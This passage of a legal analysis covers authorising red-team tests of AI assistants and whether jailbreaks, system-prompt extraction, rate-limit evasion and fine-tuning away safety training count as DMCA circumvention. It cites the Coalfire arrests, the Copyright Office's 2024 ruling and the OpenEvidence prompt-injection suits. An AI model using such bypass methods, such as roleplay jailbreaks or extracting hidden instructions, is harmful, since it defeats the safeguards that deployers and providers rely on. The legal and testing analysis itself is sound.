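The simplest solution is to stay within the provider's terms. Testers can still check whether the assistant gives correct answers about fees, treats customers equally whatever dialect they write in, or reveals documents that the deployer failed to protect, as long as they follow the rules on automated use and content.

Testers can also leave the provider's model out of part of the test. For example, to find out whether the deployer's server would carry out a harmful command from the model, they can write the command themselves and send it straight to the server, as if the model had produced it. They can do this without sending the provider any prompts. The test cannot show how often the real model would issue such a command, so it can supplement a test of the whole product but cannot replace one.

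A tester can also join the provider's own testing or bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. OpenAI invites hackers acting in good faith to report vulnerabilities and sets out detailed rules on a separate bounty page. Such programmes permit testing only under their own conditions. A security bounty may exclude reports of harmful answers, and a programme for the provider's own chatbot may not cover a bank's customised version. In 2024 Anthropic ran an invitation-only programme that paid for jailbreaks of a new safety system and covered only that system.

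The programme's rules can also clash with the client's. OpenAI requires people who send it encrypted incident reports to share the information "unconditionally". A testing firm bound by its client's confidentiality terms would need the client's agreement before sending anything on those terms. Getting into a programme can be difficult too. Longpre and colleagues reported that researchers had the impression that knowing OpenAI employees improved access to its programmes, and said that applicants without connections might receive no reply.

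The third way is to get the provider's written consent for the particular test. This suits work that the terms forbid and no programme covers, such as repeated attempts to defeat the guardrails of a customised assistant. The consent should identify the accounts, model, dates and methods, and name the terms that the provider agrees not to enforce. It should also commit the provider to keeping the accounts open, because an automatic abuse filter may otherwise suspend them soon after testing begins. Someone with authority to bind the provider must sign it, so an email from a salesperson might not be enough.

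A large customer has a better chance of getting this consent than a small one, but a provider may refuse both. If the provider refuses, the deployer should remove the affected tests from the statement of work. Leaving them in would pass the risk to the tester, who has less influence over the provider than a paying customer does.

### Standing permissions from cloud hosts

Cloud hosts solved part of this problem for conventional penetration tests by publishing standing permissions, which let customers test their own systems without asking each time. Amazon Web Services allows this for a list of its services but restricts some methods, such as denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system until it stops working. Microsoft stopped requiring advance approval for Azure tests in 2017 and publishes rules of engagement that forbid testers from accessing other customers' data. Google Cloud doesn't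 require notice either, as long as customers follow its policies and affect only their own projects.

The three permissions differ more in form than in substance. Amazon's customers need to check the list of services, while Microsoft's and Google's mainly need to check which conduct is forbidden and the boundaries of their own accounts. None of the permissions covers the host's shared equipment or another customer's data.

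A host's standing permission also might not cover a model that the host sells. For example, Amazon and Google both offer Anthropic's models through their clouds. A customer may have permission to attack its own web server there but still need to follow separate terms when sending prompts to the model. The parties should read both the host's testing policy and the model's terms, even if one company bills for both.

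### The Coalfire arrests in Iowa

A signed letter can fail to protect a tester if the signer lacked authority, or if someone else disputes that authority. Two employees of the security firm Coalfire, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, faced this problem in September 2019. The Iowa Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts, had hired Coalfire to test the security of its computers and buildings. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa prosecutors drop charges against men hired to test their security* (2020), the contract let the testers impersonate staff and enter restricted areas, but forbade them to force doors open or subvert alarms.

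The testers carried a letter of authorisation listing the telephone numbers of state employees who could vouch for them. The client had asked that nobody warn the local police. Shortly after midnight on 11 September, the two men found a door of the Dallas County Courthouse unlocked. They closed it, opened it again by working a plastic cutting board through the gap, set off the alarm and waited for officers.

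The testers described what followed in a court filing, The Civil Rights Lawyer's *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Facts in Resistance to Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). A sergeant phoned a court official who had signed the letter, and the official confirmed that it covered the situation. A deputy told the testers they could leave. Then Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived and told them that the courthouse belonged to the county, not the court. Within about two minutes, he had told deputies that the men were going to jail.

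The testers spent about 20 hours in jail on charges of burglary and possessing burglary tools. Their bail rose from $5,000 each to $50,000 at the first hearing. The magistrate later said that knowing who had hired the men would have been relevant to setting bail. Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass and dropped them on 30 January 2020. Coalfire described the work as a standard penetration test and accepted that the sheriff had meant to protect the public (*Cybersecurity Testing Team Exonerated after Iowa Arrests*, 2020).

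Both sides had evidence for their view of who controlled the building. The county owned it, and the sheriff, who was responsible for carrying out its security rules, described the Judicial Branch in testimony as a "rent-free tenant". But the state courts had offices and courtrooms inside, a judge chaired the security committee, and the Iowa Supreme Court had banned weapons from the public areas of every courthouse in the state.

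The testers and court officials also disagreed about what the permission covered. One part of the rules of engagement set working hours of 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. Mountain time, although Iowa is in the Central time zone. Another part allowed physical tests "during the day and evening". The testers pointed out that the rules also permitted lockpicking, but court officials later said they had not meant to authorise break-ins or visits outside business hours. KrebsOnSecurity also quotes a report that one contact listed on the letter did not answer the deputies' calls and another doubted that the men had permission to break in. That report is hard to reconcile with the testers' account of the sergeant's call, unless the deputies reached more than one official.

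DeMercurio and Wynn sued the county and the sheriff in 2021. According to *Lawsuit over ‘authorized’ courthouse burglary bounces back to state court* (Kauffman, 2023), the county argued that the state court administrator had no authority to permit entry to a county-owned building. Federal judge Stephen Locher was inclined to agree with the testers that the Judicial Branch could control access to courthouses, but he found it unclear whether the branch could do so independently of officials such as the sheriff. The testers therefore could not show a clearly established constitutional right not to be arrested, and Locher sent their remaining claims back to a state court.

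On 21 January 2026, the county and the sheriff agreed to pay the two men $600,000, according to a statement by the men's lawyer, Martin Diaz, in The Civil Rights Lawyer's *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (2026). The settlement did not resolve the question of authority. Reason's *Brickbat* (2026) reports that Leonard continued to call the testers' actions illegal after prosecutors had dropped the charges.

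The case concerned a building and Iowa's burglary law, so it does not show how a court would apply the CFAA to a chatbot, but it is relevant in practice. Coalfire's chief executive, Tom McAndrew, told KrebsOnSecurity that the firm had not known which things the state owned and which the county owned. He said that when a client's chief security officer asked for tests of certain IP addresses, the firm would typically have accepted that as enough. A security officer at a deployer can likewise ask for tests of an AI assistant without knowing whose computers run it.

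### Putting the consents into the contract

The contract should begin with a schedule of component owners. For each model, server, data store and tool, the schedule should give the owner's legal name, the account or address under test, the permitted methods and the document that grants permission. The deployer's engineers are best placed to complete it because they can trace where a request goes. The deployer's lawyers can then check what each supplier's contract allows. Any component without an identified owner stays out of scope.

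Next comes a warranty of authority, a contractual promise that the client really has the power to give the permission it is giving. A short version might read:

> The Client warrants that it may authorise the tests listed in Schedule A for each component it owns or controls. For every other component, the Client has attached the owner's written consent. The Tester will not begin work on a component until its entry is complete.

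If the promise is false, the tester can seek compensation from the client. A written warranty may also help show that the tester honestly believed the access was authorised, which matters because the CFAA offence requires intentional access without authorisation. But the warranty binds only the client, so it would not have stopped the sheriff in Iowa, and it would not stop a provider from closing an account.

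The warranty's financial value depends on whether the tester can enforce it. In The Civil Rights Lawyer statement, Diaz complained that legislation made the Iowa Judicial Branch immune from suit over the arrests. A firm working for a public body should ask whether similar immunity would block a claim under the warranty, and one working for a small start-up should ask whether the company could afford to pay.

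The parties should attach the consents to the contract before work begins. If a supplier has already given permission through its standard terms or a standing policy, they can attach a dated copy and mark the passage they rely on. Otherwise they need a signed letter. If one consent arrives late, testing can begin on the other components, as long as no test indirectly reaches the system whose owner has not yet consented. An ordinary question to an assistant may reach that system if it triggers a call to an outside tool.

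The Iowa case suggests some details for the letters. Each should state the time zone and name a contact who knows what the owner has approved and will answer the phone during testing hours. The contract should also specify which document prevails if two conflict, so that nobody has to choose between "6 a.m. to 6 p.m." and "day and evening" during a test. If an owner withdraws consent, the tester should stop work on that component at once, and the client should still pay for the work already done.

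## Whether getting past a model's safeguards is circumvention

A provider that has not agreed to a test can object under its terms of use, and perhaps under the CFAA. It may also claim that the tester violated section 1201 of the DMCA by getting past the model's safeguards. That claim depends on two definitions that Congress wrote in 1998, when it was worried about people making and distributing near-perfect digital copies.

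### The two definitions

Under section 1201(a)(3), to "circumvent" a technological measure means to descramble or decrypt a work, or otherwise to "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" the measure, without the copyright owner's authority. A measure "effectively controls access to a work" if it ordinarily "requires the application of information, or a process or a treatment", with the owner's authority, to gain access to the work.

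A company suing a tester for circumvention therefore has to show four things:

- A copyrighted work lies behind the measure.
- People must supply information, or go through a process or treatment, to reach that work.
- The tester avoided, bypassed, removed, deactivated or impaired the measure.
- The copyright owner had not authorised this.

A newspaper's paid archive meets the first two conditions if subscribers need a password to read it. Someone who exploits a software bug to skip the log-in page meets the other two. The word "effectively" refers to how a measure works, not how strong it is, so a weak password system can still qualify.

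A chatbot's refusal is harder to fit into this scheme. Suppose a model refuses to write a fraud script, and the tester gets the script by rephrasing the request as a scene in a play. The tester has only typed text into the ordinary input box. The script did not exist until the model wrote it, so it is unclear which copyrighted work the tester accessed.

### The 2024 request for an exemption

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) contains the fullest official analysis of this problem. In it, Shira Perlmutter, who headed the office as Register of Copyrights, advised the Librarian of Congress on that year's exemptions. Jonathan Weiss had petitioned for an exemption to let people get past access controls on generative AI models to research bias. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council (a group that seeks legal protection for security research) and the policy company OpenPolicy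 asked for a wider version covering other harmful output. Klyman, Longpre and other academics joined them.

The supporters thought that account requirements, rate limits (caps on how many requests a user may send in a given time) and guardrails might count as access controls. They argued that the research copied little or nothing protected by copyright, that any copying was fair use, and that fear of legal action and account suspension was putting researchers off. John T. Lynch Jr., who headed the Justice Department's computer crime section, and Senator Mark Warner each wrote to the office to stress the value of research into the safety and trustworthiness of AI.

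Three sets of opponents filed comments. ACT, a trade group for app developers, said the proposal had no clear limits and could damage "all software markets". The bodies that license the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs feared that an exemption for any device with AI in it would cover disc players and televisions. Joint Creators II, a coalition of copyright owners' groups, complained that the supporters had not identified the measures they wanted to get past. The disc licensors and Joint Creators II also said that the real obstacle was terms of use, and that the Copyright Office had no power to waive them.

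The disc licensors said that defeating a guardrail does not change a person's access to the underlying copyrighted work, which helps testers. But no model provider filed an opposition under its own name, so a provider that sues a tester can still argue that guardrails are access controls.

### Account log-ins

Perlmutter treated log-in systems as a clear example of an access control. A user must supply a password, an API key or some other credential, which is the "application of information" that the definition requires. A tester who breaks into the log-in system itself, for example through a backdoor, could therefore violate section 1201.

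The supporters had described milder conduct by researchers, such as opening an account while intending to break the terms of use, returning after a ban with a different credit card and phone number, or borrowing a colleague's account. In each case the log-in system receives a valid credential and works as its designers intended.

Most federal trial courts that have considered the use of a valid password without permission have held that it is not circumvention, according to the U.S. Copyright Office. In a 2004 New York case, *I.M.S. v. Berkshire*, the defendant had entered an online service with a password that the service's owner had generated. The court found that the defendant had not bypassed the password system in its "gatekeeping capacity". In 2023 a California court held that circumvention requires some manipulation of the technological measure, and that someone else obtaining a password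 is not enough.

On this reading, section 1201 covers disabling a password check but may not cover entering with a stolen password, because it concerns interference with the access control itself. The CFAA and contract law can still apply to someone who uses a stolen password. Perlmutter noted that finding the conduct outside section 1201 did not mean she approved of it.

### Rate limits

Suppose a provider accepts 60 requests a minute and a tester has 600 to send. The tester's software can use exponential backoff, which means waiting whenever the provider returns an error and waiting longer if the error comes back. Perlmutter considered this closer to obeying the limit than evading it, and pointed out that OpenAI's documentation explained how to do it.

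She also doubted that a rate limit is an access control, because it requires users to limit their requests rather than supply something, such as a password. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that the Copyright Office must consult on exemptions, reached the same conclusion for a different reason. It reasoned that a rate limit takes effect only after the user has reached the program.

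A tester can also spread requests across several IP addresses so that they seem to come from different users. Perlmutter thought this probably fell outside section 1201 too, although it looks more like evasion. She relied on CouponCabin v. Savings.com, a 2016 decision by a federal court in Indiana. CouponCabin's website had blocked all traffic from certain cloud and internet providers, including legitimate users. Because the defendants could still reach the site through other providers, the court found that the block did not effectively control access. Perlmutter called the evidence on this technique thin, so her view of it is less secure than her view of backoff.

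### Guardrails

The U.S. Copyright Office considered filters, hidden instructions and safety training. Some filters search for banned words, while others use a second model to check whether a prompt or an answer breaks the rules. Safety training changes the model's own parameters.

Perlmutter found that none of these effectively controls access to a work, because users do not have to supply anything special to get past them. An almost unlimited variety of ordinary prompts passes through the filters. Even if checking every prompt is itself "a process", as a company might argue, a user who asks a harmless question and gets an answer has already used the same model and filters, so it is hard to name any further work that a jailbreak gives access to.

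The boundary between permitted and forbidden prompts is also blurred. Perlmutter cited a study in which OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content even when nobody was trying to evade them. In a test on a sample of 200 requests, Nvidia's guardrail software blocked 97% to 99% of the harmful requests, but also 2% to 5% of the helpful ones. These error rates show that guardrails sort requests by probability rather than granting access to people with the right credential. They do not settle the legal question, because an access control does not have to work well to count as one.

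Her second reason concerned the act of circumvention. A jailbreak prompt goes through the same processing as any other prompt. It may defeat the purpose of a guardrail, but the filter still runs and the model's training is unchanged. "Jailbreaking" a phone is different, despite the shared name, because it gives the user access to its operating system to install or remove software.

In Perlmutter's view, the prompting technique closest to conventional lock-breaking was the adversarial suffix, a string of seemingly random text that makes a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Even a suffix might not bypass or impair the model's training any more than a cleverly worded question does. Some ordinary prompts produce forbidden answers by accident, and it would be strange to call that circumvention.

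Researchers can also weaken a model's safety training by fine-tuning the model (training it further on their own examples). Unlike a jailbreak prompt, fine-tuning changes the model. Perlmutter still thought a section 1201 claim would be hard to win, partly because harmless fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken the same safety training.

### System prompts and NTIA's disagreement

NTIA agreed with Perlmutter about accounts and rate limits but not about every jailbreak. NTIA considered it circumvention when a researcher tricks a model into revealing a system prompt that the developer has trained it not to disclose. Perlmutter replied that jailbreak prompts, as the supporters had described them, were unlikely to qualify as circumvention.

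NTIA's example, extracting a system prompt, avoids one weakness of the usual claim that bypassing guardrails is circumvention. In the usual case, the tester gets the model to produce something new, such as a fraud script. A system prompt is existing text that someone wanted to keep hidden and that users ordinarily cannot see. A long one may contain enough original writing for copyright to protect it.

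Training a model never to reveal its instructions may not meet the definition of an access control. A password system opens when someone enters the right password, but there may be nothing an authorised user could type to make such a model disclose its instructions. It is then hard to say that the training "requires the application of information" to gain access. A company could strengthen its claim by keeping the instructions behind a real password and showing that the tester got around it. Without a password, Perlmutter's reading fits the statutory wording better, but her disagreement with NTIA makes extracting a system prompt the riskiest kind of jailbreak under section 1201.

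### Why the Librarian refused the exemption

The supporters had to show that section 1201 was preventing lawful research, or probably would within the next three years. Perlmutter accepted that the research was valuable and likely non-infringing. She thought that if any of it did raise a copyright claim, all four factors courts weigh in deciding fair use would favour the researchers. But she recommended refusal because she found that section 1201 was not the obstacle to the research.

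Most of the obstacles described in the evidence would remain if Congress repealed section 1201. Because a provider runs the service, it could still close accounts, limit purchases, change a model halfway through a study or withhold technical details of the model's output. An exemption would give researchers a defence against one legal claim without requiring providers to let them have an account.

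The supporters' best examples fitted this explanation. One was *Masterkey*, a study of jailbreaks. It left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main experiments, though it included a smaller test, because Ernie was optimised for Chinese and repeated failed jailbreaks led to account suspensions. The U.S. Copyright Office accepted the study as evidence that suspensions and rate limits had hampered research. But *Masterkey* did not say that its researchers would have bypassed Baidu's controls if section 1201 had allowed it.

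In another example, Midjourney banned an artist who was investigating it. The artist opened two more accounts, lost those and the subscription fees too, and finished the project. Midjourney added a warning to its terms about "legal action" against users who try to violate other people's intellectual property rights. Perlmutter found no sign that Midjourney had threatened the artist with a section 1201 claim.

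The supporters also said that the law had a chilling effect, with researchers avoiding projects for fear of being sued. Perlmutter said they did not need to produce a threatening letter, but they had no example of a project dropped because of section 1201. Longpre and colleagues, who were among the supporters, had also argued that a legal safe harbour would not stop account suspensions. That was a good reason to ask companies for account protection, but it weakened the case for an exemption from section 1201.

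NTIA gave more weight to the academics' statements. It reasonably observed that liability under section 1201 can be more serious than liability for breaking a user agreement, so removing the section 1201 liability could matter even if the other remained. A researcher who drops a project on a lawyer's advice may also leave little public evidence of it. Still, Perlmutter thought a claim over the conduct described was unlikely to succeed, and without examples she could not find that fear of such a claim was likely to hold back research.

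She also worried that if the government exempted some AI researchers from section 1201, a court might infer that everyone else doing the same thing was breaking it. Refusing the exemption avoided that inference.

The supporters' draft also required permission from whoever owned or operated the computer, even though their complaint was about companies that refused permission. NTIA proposed dropping that condition. Perlmutter had "significant reservations" about an exemption for work on other people's servers, since running a large model costs money and heavy unauthorised use might make free or cheap services harder to offer. She also declined NTIA's request to read the existing exemption for security research as covering some of this work.

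### How far the 2024 finding reaches

A tester can cite Perlmutter's analysis in court, but it does not bind a judge. The Librarian's rule sets which uses are exempt from section 1201 for three years, but courts interpret the section when a company sues. Perlmutter found only that the conduct "does not appear" to fall under section 1201 on the evidence before her. She left open whether copyright protects AI models and whether people who use a hosted model ever gain access to it in the legal sense.

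The finding covers only generative AI systems that run on a provider's servers. The supporters had offered no example of section 1201 obstructing research on downloaded models or on devices with AI built in. Testers have fewer practical problems with a downloaded model, but their legal position can be worse if the developer has encrypted it. If a tester decrypts a model stored in a phone app to study its weights, that is a problem because the definition of circumvention includes decrypting a work. The tester could still dispute whether copyright protects the weights, but could not claim to have only entered a prompt.

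Perlmutter's evidence also came mainly from tests in which someone typed prompts into a chatbot or image generator. Many current systems can also open files and use other software. If a tester gets a bank's AI assistant to fetch a confidential report from a password-protected store, the case involves a conventional access control and possibly a copyrighted document. The tester could argue that the assistant used a valid credential, as the defendants did in the log-in cases. The bank could answer that the people in those cases entered a password, while this tester never had one. The 2024 analysis does not resolve that dispute, so the drafters of a contract that allows tests of connected tools should not rely on it to do so.

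### The OpenEvidence suits

When Perlmutter wrote, she saw no indication that the owners of hosted AI systems had used section 1201 to deter this kind of research. Four months later, OpenEvidence alleged in a lawsuit that Pathway had violated the DMCA by using stolen credentials and prompts. Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025) reports that Pathway allegedly posed as a medical provider in Pensacola, Florida, to get past a restriction on non-medical use, then sent dozens of prompts designed to reveal how the product worked.

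Those allegations describe two acts that need separate treatment under section 1201. Most trial courts have held that entering with someone else's credential falls outside the section, so that part of the claim faced unfavourable precedent, however strong it might have been under the CFAA. Perlmutter and NTIA disagreed about the second act, prompting the model to disclose its hidden instructions. A ruling on it could have shown which of them a court would follow.

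The Pathway case produced no such ruling. OpenEvidence dropped it "without prejudice", Bloomberg Law reports, keeping the right to bring the claims again. In June 2025 OpenEvidence had also sued two more competitors. It accused one of them, Veracity Health, of breaking OpenEvidence's terms of service to obtain information from the product. The two companies had reached a settlement by 31 October and expected to agree the final terms within 30 days, according to a letter filed with the court that day and reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025).

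The other was Doximity, and OpenEvidence's suit again included a DMCA claim. *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection* reports that the complaint accused Doximity's engineers of pretending to be doctors and manipulating the AI into revealing proprietary code. OpenEvidence also sued two of Doximity's technical leaders personally. In September 2025 Doximity asked the judge to dismiss the case, saying OpenEvidence was trying to "use the courts to stifle fair competition" (Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* (2025)). Two months later, two of OpenEvidence's rivals accused it of a campaign of "deceit, harassment and defamation".

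Those replies attack OpenEvidence's motives, which would not determine whether a prompt can circumvent an access control. A defendant could use Perlmutter's analysis to answer the DMCA claim more directly, by arguing that the log-in system received a valid credential and the model processed the prompts like any others.

The judge let the Doximity case go ahead, but that decision did not establish that the allegations were true, and the companies settled in October 2026. None of the three suits produced a final judgment on whether the prompts were circumvention.

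The suits show that a company will plead section 1201 over prompts, which the supporters of the exemption could not show in 2024. They are weaker evidence of the risk to a safety researcher, since all three defendants were competitors. A company has less reason to sue a tester who uses their own account, keeps the findings confidential and reports them to the company, although neither definition contains an exception for good motives.

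### Requests, blocks and bot checks

Courts have recently considered access controls in another kind of AI case, publishers' lawsuits against companies that collect web pages. Many websites publish a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that automated programs should leave alone, but a program can ignore it. Sookman (2025) reports that on 15 December 2025 Judge Stein, in the federal court in Manhattan, held in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* that ignoring robots.txt to collect pages does not violate the DMCA's ban on circumvention. It was the first such ruling in AI copyright litigation.

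Robots.txt does not fit the definition of an access control, because it expresses the owner's wishes but does not require a visitor to supply anything to gain access. A system prompt that tells a model not to discuss a subject, or a usage policy that forbids jailbreaks, has a similar weakness. The comparison is less exact for a filter that stops an answer from reaching the user.

This was a pretrial ruling on which claims could go forward, and the judge let others proceed, including one under another part of the DMCA that covers removing information identifying a work's owner. OpenAI benefited from the ruling's narrow reading of circumvention when a publisher sued it, but an AI provider suing a tester over jailbreaks would need a broad reading.

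Reddit's suit against SerpApi and Perplexity concerned a stronger barrier. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), Google protects its search results with SearchGuard, which uses CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to tell people from machines) and other automated challenges to block software. Reddit alleged that SerpApi's tool got past SearchGuard by routing traffic through other computers and imitating human behaviour, and that Perplexity used the tool to collect Reddit content from the results. Reddit claimed circumvention and trafficking in circumvention technology.

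A CAPTCHA is more like a password than robots.txt is, because the visitor has to complete a task before the page will load. Reddit's theory therefore has more support in the words "a process or a treatment" when it is applied to a CAPTCHA. The counterargument is that any human visitor can see the same pages, much as CouponCabin's customers could reach its website from an unblocked network. An AI tester who uses automated software to send prompts through a chatbot's public web page may have to defeat a bot check, and so run into this problem without meaning to. Perlmutter's reasoning about jailbreak prompts would not cover that step. Using the provider's API with a valid key avoids the issue.

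Anti-circumvention claims have become more common. *The Article III Standing Problem for AI Scraping Anti-Circumvention Claims* (Vandevelde, Samplin and colleagues, 2026) explains that plaintiffs turned to the DMCA after ordinary copyright claims against AI companies ran into disputes over fair use and ownership. It argues that the new claims are vulnerable on standing, the constitutional rule that anyone who sues in federal court must have suffered a real injury. A tester sued over a harmless prompt might raise the same objection, though a provider that had spent money investigating the test could reply that the expense was an injury.

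### The 2027 rulemaking

The Librarian's refusal lasts only until the next round of exemptions, which is now under way. Perlmutter invited AI researchers to return with better evidence. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), petitions closed on 24 August 2026. On 28 October the office published a notice that sorted the proposals for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters' comments and evidence are due on 7 December 2026, opponents' on 22 February 2027 and replies on 22 March. People who take neither side can comment in the first and last of these stages.

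It is unclear whether any of the ten classes covers research on AI models. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) mentions classes for captioning, disc playback, smart TVs, video games and repair. It mentions none for AI research, but it does not list all ten. The office intends to recommend renewing the exemption for good-faith security research, which leaves the legal position of people who test models for bias and harmful output unchanged since 2024.

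The notice does address AI in a reply to a publishers' association. The office confirmed there that an existing exemption for academic text and data mining lets researchers at nonprofit institutions circumvent access controls to compile training data for AI models. The exemption does not cover testing someone else's model.

If one of the ten classes covers AI testing, its supporters will need the evidence that was missing in 2024. They will have to identify a particular access control, explain how the research gets past it, and show that section 1201, rather than the provider's power to close accounts, is preventing the research. The OpenEvidence complaints would help show that the legal risk is real, but an example of a researcher who dropped a project after a company threatened a section 1201 claim would be stronger evidence.

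A new exemption would take effect in October 2027 at the earliest. If none of the ten classes covers AI research, the next regular opportunity is in 2030.

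## How a waiver of circumvention claims works

A tester who does not want to wait for an exemption can ask the company for permission. Permission is an unusually strong answer to a circumvention claim because section 1201(a)(3), as printed in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 12*, defines circumvention as bypassing an access control "without the authority of the copyright owner". If the owner has given that authority in writing, one element of the violation is missing, whoever brings the case.

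A waiver in the strict sense is weaker because the company that signs it gives up only its own claim. The bypassing may still be a violation, and anyone else with a right to sue keeps that right. People use "DMCA waiver" for both kinds of wording, so a tester has to read the clause to see which it contains.

### Four kinds of promise

A company can protect a tester in four legal forms, which drafters often combine.

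| Form | What it does | When it takes effect | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant of authority | Makes the bypassing lawful under section 1201(a) | Before the test, for acts within its scope | Defeats anyone's claim, if the signer owns the copyright in the work behind the control |
| Covenant not to sue | Promises that the company will not bring a claim | On signing; it can cover future acts | The company that made the promise |
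| Release | Ends claims that already exist | On signing, usually after the test | The company that signed |
| Waiver | Gives up a right that the company has or may acquire | When the company makes it | The company that made it |

Suppose a tester gets around the password on a bank's document store on Monday. If the bank owns the documents and authorised the test the week before, the tester has not circumvented anything. If the bank only made a covenant not to sue, the tester may have committed a violation but can use the promise as a defence if the bank sues. A release signed on Friday ends the bank's claim over Monday's test but does not cover a test the following week. A waiver also stops the bank from suing, but the bank may be able to withdraw it for later tests if the tester gave nothing in return, while a paid contract makes withdrawal harder.

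disclose.io, a project that publishes free policy texts for organisations that invite reports of security flaws, grades policies partly on this difference. In its *Level 3 — Partial Safe Harbor*, the organisation promises not to take action against researchers but does not authorise their testing. disclose.io warns that anti-circumvention laws still apply to a researcher in that position. To reach the next level, the organisation has to authorise the testing expressly.

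Only the copyright owner of the work behind a control, or someone acting for the owner, can authorise testers to bypass that control, regardless of who built it. The bank wrote its assistant's system prompt, so it can authorise testers to extract that text even though OpenAI trained the model to keep such instructions hidden. OpenAI could still object under its terms of use, and the bank cannot authorise anyone to access OpenAI's weights. If an outside consultant wrote the prompt, the consultant may own the copyright unless the contract transferred it to the bank.

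### Two exemptions that consent can open

Consent also matters because two existing exemptions from section 1201 for security work can depend on permission from whoever owns or operates the computer, even if someone else owns the copyright.

Congress wrote section 1201(j), on security testing, into the DMCA itself. A tester who relies on it must meet these conditions:

- The tester accesses a computer, system or network solely for good-faith testing, investigation or correction of a "security flaw or vulnerability".
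- The owner or operator of that computer, system or network has authorised the access.
- The test does not infringe copyright or break any other law, including the CFAA.

A court must also consider what the tester did with the results. The tester's case is stronger if they used the results only to improve the owner's or operator's security, or shared them directly with the system's developer, and weaker if they handled them in a way that made infringement, a privacy violation or a security breach easier.

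The exemption for good-faith security research is one of the Librarian's temporary exemptions, and its current version is in 37 CFR 201.40 (Federal Register, 2024). It covers only computer programs, which must run on a device that the tester lawfully acquired or on a computer whose owner or operator has authorised the work. The purpose must again be solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability. The tester must work in an environment designed to avoid harm to people, use the results primarily to promote the security or safety of that class of devices or its users, and not handle the results in a way that facilitates copyright infringement.

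Suppose the bank's document store runs on software licensed from a vendor. The bank cannot give the vendor's authority as copyright owner, so the bank's waiver alone would not affect a claim by the vendor. But the bank operates the computer, so it can authorise a security test there. A tester who meets the other conditions can then use either exemption against the vendor's claim.

For a hosted model, the owner or operator is the provider or its cloud host, so the bank's permission is not enough for either exemption to cover tests of OpenAI's servers. If the tester runs a downloaded model on their own machine, the regulatory exemption may apply without anyone's permission.

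The exemption in section 1201(j) does not apply if the test breaks another law. A tester who goes outside the agreed scope and violates the CFAA can therefore lose the exemption. The regulatory exemption can still apply when a test breaks another law, but it is no defence to a claim under that law.

The regulatory exemption and section 1201(j) also treat tools differently. The exemption covers the act of bypassing but not making or supplying software for it. Section 1201(j) covers tools made solely for permitted security testing, but only if they do not "otherwise" violate the ban on tools. That condition is close to circular, and it is hard to say how much protection remains.

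Although the Copyright Office plans to recommend renewing the regulatory exemption, a testing contract that runs past October 2027 should not depend on it.

Testing for bias or harmful output may fall outside both exemptions. A chatbot that gives worse loan advice to people who write in one dialect has a serious fault, but probably not a "security flaw or vulnerability". The word "solely" is a further problem, because a test for both bias and security flaws has two purposes. The regulation's reference to safety does not solve this, since it concerns how the results are used, and the tester must still be looking for a security flaw.

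The failed request for a separate AI exemption suggests that its supporters also doubted the existing ones were enough. Defining bias as a "vulnerability" in the contract would not solve the problem, because a court would still have to interpret the words in the statute and the regulation. But a copyright owner can permit bypassing for any purpose, so a tester looking for bias should rely on the owner's grant of authority and treat the exemptions as possible extra protection.

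Testers hired by public bodies may also be able to use section 1201(e), which exempts lawfully authorised information-security work under a contract with the federal government, a state or a local government. Unlike the regulatory exemption, it applies to the whole of section 1201, including the bans on tools. But the work has to identify and address vulnerabilities in a government computer, computer system or computer network. Testing a city's chatbot that runs on a private company's servers may not qualify, and testing for bias is again a poor fit.

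### Who can sue, and for how much

Section 1203 lets "any person injured" by a violation sue in federal court. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports on a 2026 ruling in Reddit's suit against SerpApi and Perplexity. The court refused SerpApi's request to limit Section 1203 suits to copyright owners. It also accepted, at this early stage, that Reddit might have lost profits and suffered harm to its reputation.

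The control in that case, SearchGuard, belonged to Google. The court held that Reddit had to show only that copyright holders had broadly authorised measures to control access, not that they had approved SearchGuard itself. Another federal court, in northern California, had dismissed Google's own claims against SerpApi because Google had not alleged enough about the terms of its licences. So the company that runs a control and the company whose content lies behind it may both try to sue, with different chances of success. In an AI test, the possible claimants include the provider, the deployer and perhaps a supplier of documents or filters, and a waiver from one does not stop the others from suing.

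A claimant who wins can choose either compensation for its actual loss plus any profit the tester made from the violation, or statutory damages, which don't require proof of the amount lost. For circumvention, Congress set statutory damages at $200 to $2,500 per "act of circumvention, device, product, component, offer, or performance of service". A circumvention claim does not require a minimum loss, whereas a CFAA suit usually requires a loss of at least $5,000.

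If a company proved 1,000 acts, the limits would be:

- Minimum: 1,000 × $200 = $200,000
- Maximum: 1,000 × $2,500 = $2.5 million

Automated software can send 1,000 prompts in minutes. Even if a court accepted that prompting can be circumvention, it is unsettled whether each prompt would count as a separate act.

Courts have counted violations differently in other industries. Vondran Legal, a law firm, describes a case that the television company DISH won over unauthorised streams on Sportsbay. Using six months of traffic data, the court found 2,469,250 violations and awarded the $200 minimum for each, a total of $493,850,000. This was a default judgment, so nobody contested the count. Vondran Legal also quotes a court that allowed the phone company TracFone statutory damages for each mobile phone the defendants had altered or sold.

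In an AI case, the size of the award would depend heavily on which unit the court counted. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 prompts from five accounts to get past one filter. A court that counted filters would award between $200 and $2,500. If it counted accounts, the award would be between $1,000 and $12,500, and if it counted prompts, between $200,000 and $2.5 million.

A court may reduce or cancel the damages if the tester proves that they did not know, and had no reason to believe, that they were breaking the law. It must cancel them if a nonprofit educational institution proves the same. Written permission would be good evidence of this, even if the person who signed it turned out to lack authority. A court can triple the damages for a new violation within three years of a final judgment over an earlier one.

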